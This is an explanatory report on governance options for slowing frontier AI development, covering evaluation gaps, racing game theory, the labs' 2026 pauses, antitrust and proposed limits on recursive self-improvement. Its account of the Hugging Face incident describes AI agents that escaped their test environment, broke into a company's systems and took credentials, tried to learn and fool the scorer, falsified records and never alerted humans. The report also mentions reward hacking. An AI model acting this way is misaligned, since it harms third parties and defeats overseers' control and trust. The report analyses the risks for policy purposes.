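# Governance options for limiting development of capable AI systems whose behaviour is poorly understood

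## What is poorly understood, and where can a limit be set?

Limits on AI development are laws, agreements between states and voluntary commitments that slow, stop or set conditions on the creation of more capable AI systems. The debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Proposals include a ban on using AI to improve AI, caps on computing power, and a treaty to halt the most advanced work everywhere. AI sceptics and academics once led the campaign for a slowdown, but by 2026 founders and chief scientists of the leading laboratories had joined it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring its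 models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

The case against slowing down is also serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that not building the technology would either forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. He favours pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

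Developers have several ways to make a model more capable. If a rule restricts one, competition gives them a reason to shift their effort to the others, which is called substitution. Whether the restriction reduces risk depends largely on how much substitution follows, and that depends on how developers make these models.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, made of layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts, piece by piece, what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data. After "The capital of France is" it might give "Paris" a probability of 60%. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable, and repeats this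 process through trillions of words. The model acquires rules of grammar and facts of geography without anyone entering them, because they improve its predictions.

Developers get more capability from pretraining by using a larger model and more data. Both require more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions or finish a job. Post-training teaches it to do both, and much of this stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, an automatic check scores the attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores. If a shortcut passes the check without completing the task, training strengthens it as much as a real solution, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

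After training, the same model does better on hard problems if it can work on them for longer. It writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Each step uses inference compute, the computing power needed to run a model, so longer reasoning costs more, but the model's weights don't change. Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser, a command line or other copies of the model. A model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little supervision, is called an agent.

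Pretraining was once the main source of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use, although larger training runs still helped.

Research improves each of these stages, and AI systems now do part of that research. Better algorithms and data mean that a fixed amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues raise this trend as a concern in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A developer barred from using more training compute can therefore still improve its models by extending post-training, using more compute for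 inference, adding tools or developing better algorithms. These routes are not fully interchangeable, because post-training and inference both build on what the model learned in pretraining.

### What "poorly understood" means

Engineers understand the procedure that trains a neural network, because they wrote it, but they understand much less about the network it produces. When an ordinary program refuses a payment, a programmer can look for the line of code responsible. A neural network contains no such line, because its behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that no person chose. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can link some patterns in the weights to particular inputs or outputs, but most of those workings remain opaque, as Scher and colleagues point out.

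Developers therefore learn how a model behaves by testing it, but tests cover only some situations. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^47 prompts of ten pieces. Most of those are gibberish, but agents handle inputs many thousands of pieces long. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is roughly 3/n, so a model that passes 1,000 tests could still fail about 0.3% of the time. If 10,000 agents each performed one task, that rate would mean about 30 failures.

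Even this bound holds only if the tests resemble the situations in which the model is later used, and often they do not. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

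"Poorly understood" covers three separate gaps, one of which concerns what a model can do. Passing a test shows that the model can do at least that much with the prompt, tools and inference compute it was given, but failing is weaker evidence of what it can't do, because it might have succeeded with a longer run or a better tool.

Knowing what a model can do is not enough to predict what it will do, because a capable model could do many harmful things that it seldom or never does. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assesses whether agents would attempt harmful actions separately from whether they could. It grades the incidents it collects on two scales. "Overreach" is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and "deceptiveness" covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence.

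Why a model did what it did remains poorly understood. A developer may have a complete record of an action and still not know what in the model's weights or training produced it. Without knowing this, it is hard to tell whether a repair has removed the cause or only the symptom that showed up in tests. The chain of thought is a useful clue, but it is also model output and is not guaranteed to be complete.

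### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and use weaknesses in software. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden data. Some of the 898 tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to see what the models could do. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

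On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages on a shared internal service, and it left a request for help. Other agents answered. Over the next few days agents got onto the internet, took control of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained private data and credentials. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

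OpenAI did not at first know that its own agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for each other. An outage on 4 July led to a security investigation, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it made its role public two days later.

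OpenAI then invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company working with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Many wrote that the attack was outside their assignment, and a few held back from particular steps on ethical grounds, but such doubts rarely changed what they did. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried to.

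METR concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas early news coverage had described the attack as an attempt to steal answers and score higher. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the data. METR had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver, but agrees that reasoning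 about the scorer kept many agents going. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained the data, and the attack improved no scores.

The evidence is strong on what the agents did, fairly good on what they wrote while doing it, and much weaker on motive, if motive means whatever in the model caused the behaviour. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR had no time to inspect the motive labels in detail and could not exclude that its AI analysts had made mistakes or misled it. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case METR found was a small and obvious trial. The researchers could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because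 OpenAI had closed off access to it.

The agreed scope excluded the largest questions, so METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced such conduct. OpenAI partly answers the last question. During a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, attempts to probe off-limits systems became more frequent, and training reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the behaviour, which is about as much as a correlation from one run can support.

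There is also a dispute about whose behaviour needs explaining. OpenAI at first treated the affair mainly as a security problem and later, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object that such language draws investigators away from the test's design and management's decisions. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. The objection has some force, because OpenAI gave agents very large budgets to work on tasks that may have had no solution, and it restarted testing three days after the outage. But even if a company is at fault for running a test it could not contain, the agents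 may still have behaved in ways that nobody there predicted.

Amodei fears that a group of agents with similar inclinations and greater abilities could cause catastrophic damage. METR's investigation did not cover more severe harm, so it cannot show whether he is right. The problem does not seem confined to one company. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder.

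Long runs, tools and pooled work also extended what the agents in this incident could do. The unreleased model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size did not set it apart. METR judged that the agents, working together, reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

### Five places where a limit can bind

A rule can apply at five points, and a single proposal may use several. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, combines a cap on training compute with restrictions on research and binds a coalition of states led by the United States and China.

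- A limit on an input restricts what goes into a model, above all training compute. It works through a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule applies, such as the 10^24 FLOP beyond which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.
- A limit on a technique forbids or delays one particular way of raising capability. Examples are a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same, and a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to develop more capable ones.
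- A limit on an outcome applies when a model reaches a stated level of measured ability, whatever route its developer took. At this capability threshold the developer must add safeguards, undergo a review or halt.
- A limit that turns on evidence lets a developer proceed only after it has shown that it understands the model well enough to predict or control its behaviour. A government can impose this through a licence, the permission that a developer must obtain from an authority before it trains, uses or releases a model.
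- The choice of the party bound determines who must obey: one company, all companies in one state, or those in many states. Amodei proposes to widen the circle in steps, from outside evaluators working within Anthropic, to common standards among companies in democratic countries, to coordination with authoritarian governments.

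## Why is it hard for one developer to slow down alone?

A developer that slows down alone bears all the losses from doing so, while everyone shares the gain in safety. Its rivals can also use the time to catch up. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when this stops developers from slowing down.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally matched developers compete for profits worth 10, and each must either slow down or race. If both slow down, there is no disaster and each gets 5. If only one races, it takes 9, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The racer expects 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and its rival 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If both race, they split the market evenly, the risk of disaster is 40%, and each expects 0.6 × 5 = 3. The numbers are invented for illustration.

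| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 5, B 5 | A 0.8, B 7.2 |
| **A races** | A 7.2, B 0.8 | A 3, B 3 |

A expects 2.2 more by racing than by pacing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This makes their choice a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 3, although both would get 5 if both paced.

Even a developer that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing, so trust alone does not help. A penalty for racing solves the problem if it is larger than 2.2, or larger than 4.4 if inspectors catch only half of all violations.

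Trust matters more when racing is more dangerous. Suppose the risk is 50% with one racer and 75% with two. If its rival paces, a developer now gets only 4.5 from racing, compared with 5 from pacing. But if its rival races, it still gets more from racing (1.25) than from pacing (0.5). Each developer therefore wants to do what the other does, and pacing is the better choice only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to pace.

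If the danger is greater still, stopping can be the better choice even when the rival continues. If a second racer raised the risk from 50% to 95%, a developer facing a racing rival would expect 0.5 by pacing and 0.25 by racing. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving believes that frontier developers are already in this position. In remarks reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), he denies that they face a prisoner's dilemma and adds that each laboratory's stopping makes it easier for others to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model with the opposite result, in which the winner's advantage is so valuable that players race however large the catastrophe. The disagreement is largely about how much one developer's restraint lowers the total risk, since stopping gains nothing if a rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

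Developers also make this choice repeatedly. Suppose they play the original game once per period, and each paces until it sees the other race, after which it races for good. A developer that races first gains 2.2 once and then loses 2 in every later period. Both keep pacing if the chance of the competition continuing for another period is at least 52%. If racing goes unnoticed for one extra period, the developer that races first gains 2.2 twice, and the required chance rises to 72%.

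A developer with a large lead gives up less by slowing down. Suppose A would keep 8 of the 10 if both developers paced or both raced, 9 if only A raced, and 6.5 if only B raced. The risks are still 20% if one developer races and 40% if both do. A now does better by pacing, whatever B does. B still does better by racing; if A paces, B expects 2.8 from racing and 2 from pacing. So A slows down and B does not, which leaves a 20% risk. A's lead also shrinks, which gives it less reason to hold back.

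### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

In the best-known formal model of the problem, a team can trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.

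The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions do not affect this probability. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is shortest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally safe rival. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases lowering its safety only adds a risk *ε* of disaster. The gain and the loss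 balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if this is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

The model has two other versions, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
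|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, and reducing the enmity between them always decreases it. Information also usually raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large, adding teams can lower the risk, because weak teams that take chances seldom win against many rivals. And when *µ* and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

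Several of these results depend on strong assumptions. One is that the winner takes everything, so even a close second place is worth nothing. Another is that a disaster harms every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A developer that expected to escape the worst of it would take more risks. A third is that safety always slows development, which is only partly true of real AI research. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method that was also key to training the early AI assistants.

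The teams also choose only once, at the same time, so they cannot respond to each other. "Information" in this model means knowledge of a rival's ability, which a team uses to judge how hard it must compete. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether developers should be able to see each other's precautions or pauses.

### What changes when developers can watch each other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. Each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, neither goes past the point where the proportional gain in profit from continuing equals the risk of disaster. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If the firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until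 disaster strikes.

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. If that distrust is strong enough, the only equilibrium is a race to disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can even do harm, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the most capable model is ahead of safety research. The firms race if the danger is low and slow down without any government telling them to if it is high. In between, either outcome is stable. Hidden progress makes slowing down harder, because a firm can build a lead internally before its rival can react. The model counts only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so they may race at a level of risk that the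 public would not accept.

Nobody has measured the risk of disaster well enough to say which of these cases applies to frontier AI. But both models suggest that a developer's willingness to slow down depends heavily on what it can see of its rivals, including their unreleased AI systems.

### What developers said and did in 2026

Leading developers have said they would prefer mutual restraint. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. He replied "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*).

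The next month Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, staff at several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means of pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. Simon Willison quotes a count of 1,324 signatories, who include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao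 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

According to an early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), 9.8% of staff had signed the statement at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the statement played down the danger and that better security and oversight would not contain a self-improving superintelligence. Signing also required little of the companies, so the statement is better evidence of what many insiders fear than of what their employers will give up.

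In an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki writes that his company, OpenAI, directs its research towards RSI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he says this does not mean that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice. He writes that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, but he thinks broader intervention is needed. He hopes that, until developers share safety standards, voluntary slowdowns will become common.

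By then OpenAI had already slowed some of its work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller runs continued. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it monitored. It also slowed work on Astra, a model it thought might have critical cyberattack abilities, but released it in early September.

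OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models after further security incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position and called for common standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Without such standards, a developer that holds back has little way of knowing what precautions its rivals must take, a problem that *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) also raises.

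Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after incidents of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the two companies' pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". In November Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, to January, and said no incident had prompted the delay. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). It also adopted a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends.

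In the simplest version of the game, none of these pauses should have happened. There are several possible reasons why they did. The summer's incidents may have convinced each company that carelessness would hurt its own business. Each could also see that the other had slowed down, and a company with a lead can lose a few weeks and still be ahead. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

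The pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI continued most of its research and product work, and a company that delays pretraining can still make its models more capable in other ways. Its own work, as well as its rivals', can therefore offset the pause. How much capability either company gave up is unknown.

### Why competition law may hinder an agreement

According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), Altman talked to OpenAI staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Such a deal could solve the dilemma, but it might be illegal for competitors to agree to slow down together, even though each is generally free to do so by itself.

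Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without weighing its benefits. A joint decision to hold back better models could resemble such a deal, and a safety motive might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. Common testing standards would probably be easier to defend than an agreed pace of development, because companies could still compete while meeting the standards.

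Developers know about the problem. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, proposes an industry consortium modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act. That section gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a government-approved voluntary agreement. The consortium would share safety practices, fund independent checks and enforce coordinated delays.

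Exempting an agreed slowdown from competition law could let the companies keep prices high and newcomers out, which the law exists partly to prevent. This is a reason to keep any exemption narrow and to let a public authority, rather than the companies, decide when a delay should end.

### Amodei's plan and Karpf's objection

Amodei believes that competition can also encourage caution, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

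In the two-developer game, this is a reward for pacing. It works best for practices that are inexpensive and visible to outsiders, but delaying a profitable model for a long time is very expensive. The evidence is mainly Amodei's own experience. He concedes that a company has more influence over others when it leads, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

His three-step September plan adds outside checks and coordination. Every frontier developer would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Any agreement with authoritarian governments would have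 to address verification. The steps need not happen in strict order.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects that this leaves too much to the industry. He accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he argues, evaluators would either hope for a well-paid job at the company or lack the resources to challenge it. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

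Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment supports this objection. So does a complaint by Alex Bores, a New York legislator, to his followers that technology companies often lobby against positions they take in public. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits, as Axios reported.

The best reply is that Amodei wants legal requirements as well as goodwill. His September essay called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies. In November he proposed legislation that would mandate risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Even before evaluators have any power to punish, their honest reports can let rivals see whether a company is really holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that this can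 make restraint easier to sustain.

This answers the charge that Amodei wants only self-regulation, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic already follows some of the practices it wants the law to require, so those rules would burden it less than its rivals. Its evaluators also have access only because it consents. Karpf's objection would be much weaker if a public authority chose and paid the evaluators, and could enforce a delay that Anthropic opposed.

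## What would a ban on recursive self-improvement forbid?

Amodei and some US lawmakers want to restrict recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI already does much of the work of AI development, so the effect of a restriction depends on how it distinguishes ordinary assistance from self-improvement.

### From code assistance to a closed loop

Dario Amodei calls recursive self-improvement (RSI) "a broad spectrum of activities", in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). At one end, companies have for years used AI to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and writes that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon,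 and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the company's own history to describe the steps between these ends. Until 2023, people wrote the code. They then began to copy short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 agents edited whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic has not reached, agents would build and train models on their own. The company says that Claude, its family of models, can often find a method once a person has set the goal, but is much weaker at choosing the goal.

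Recursive self-improvement speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The generations then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, so any number of them would arrive within 24 months. If each generation is also twice as hard to develop as the one before, every generation takes 12 months. Training runs need time and chips, so real intervals could not shrink to zero.

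Anthropic is unsure whether anyone could keep recursive self-improvement safe. In its scenario for full recursive self-improvement, only computing power limits the pace. Misbehaviour that is rare at first could become more common and harder to understand, until people could no longer control the models, as The Decoder reports.

### How much of the loop AI already runs

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends on how well those models distinguish leading a project from helping with one.

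OpenAI has instead published how often its agents succeed at research tasks. In November, it reported that agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They understate progress if researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, and they overstate what agents could do across all research if researchers keep back the tasks they expect to go wrong.

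Neither figure measures how much faster the models are improving. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Calculating this requires estimating how fast they would have improved without AI, which nobody can observe. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* shows that METR's report charts the capability of Anthropic's public and internal models over time, and dates the internal ones from when most employees could use them.

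METR has also tried to estimate time savings task by task. In preliminary work that Anthropic describes, Claude estimated how long tasks would have taken without AI, and METR compared those estimates with the time people took with Claude's help. METR also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. This suggests that Claude can tell which tasks take longer, but it doesn't confirm the size of the savings, because estimates that were always double the true time would correlate just as well.

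Anthropic has also reported figures higher than a doubling of progress. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures overstate the true gain. They are also compatible with METR's. If AI makes 57% of the work eight times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the total time falls to 0.43 + 0.57/8, or about half. Even if AI did half of the work instantly, the pace would only double. The other half includes waiting for experiments to run and deciding which are worth running.

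Anthropic has begun to test that kind of decision too. It picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had followed an unproductive direction, gave several models the record up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose the best model's suggestion in 51% of comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is evidence of a trend, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

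By late 2026 the leading developers were using AI for more than simple code assistance. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. A ban on RSI in the broad sense would therefore stop work these companies do every day, while a ban on full RSI alone would currently stop nothing.

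### Bans and approval rules

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed a statement of red lines after a meeting in Beijing. Under one red line, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance". This applies to every AI system and has no time limit, but the statement is not binding.

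The scientists did not define approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, published by Clymer, Duan and colleagues in April 2025, recommends safeguards rather than a ban. These apply once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. A developer's staff should still thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems. The developer should also be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. It should quickly tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks, and protect its automation software from theft. Anthropic appears to have crossed this threshold by its own account, but "significantly" is imprecise, so another company could dispute that it had crossed it.

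Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, went further in September 2026 with a plan for the Human Control Over AI Act. According to a summary he gave CNBC, reported by Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would ban recursively self-improving models and models that, without human involvement, alter their basic goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. The bans would apply until the government had put safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would also license training and deployment, and would concentrate on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment systems, or who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system, would face criminal penalties.

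The bill's effect depends on what "recursively self-improve" means. The four companies could carry on as they are under a narrow reading, but a broad one would require them to stop using AI in much of their research until the government had set up the agency and written its rules. The part about controls is easier to apply, because whether a model has switched off its own containment is a question of fact. That part could cover an agent that had not improved any model.

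The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would measure self-improvement without forbidding anything. That would be useful because most of the published figures come from developers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is based on what a system can do rather than how its developer made it.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period would let AI systems do AI research but temporarily bar the newest model from it. Amodei proposes a law under which developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance future frontier models. An agency could later lengthen the period substantially. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

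Such a rule sets a minimum time for one turn of the loop. In the example of generations that take 12, 6 and 3 months, the fifth would take about 23 days without the rule. With a 60-day wait, no research could benefit from a new model until 60 days after it was finished, so the loop could not keep accelerating. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. But research would continue with the previous model, which is why Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, expect a modest delay.

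Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". It may use the model immediately for safety and security work, as Parekh notes. Anthropic's rule depends on the purpose of the research, whereas Amodei's proposed law would depend on whether a use enhances a later model. Anthropic's rule is broader in one respect, because it covers research on all future models, not only frontier models.

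Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland is a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

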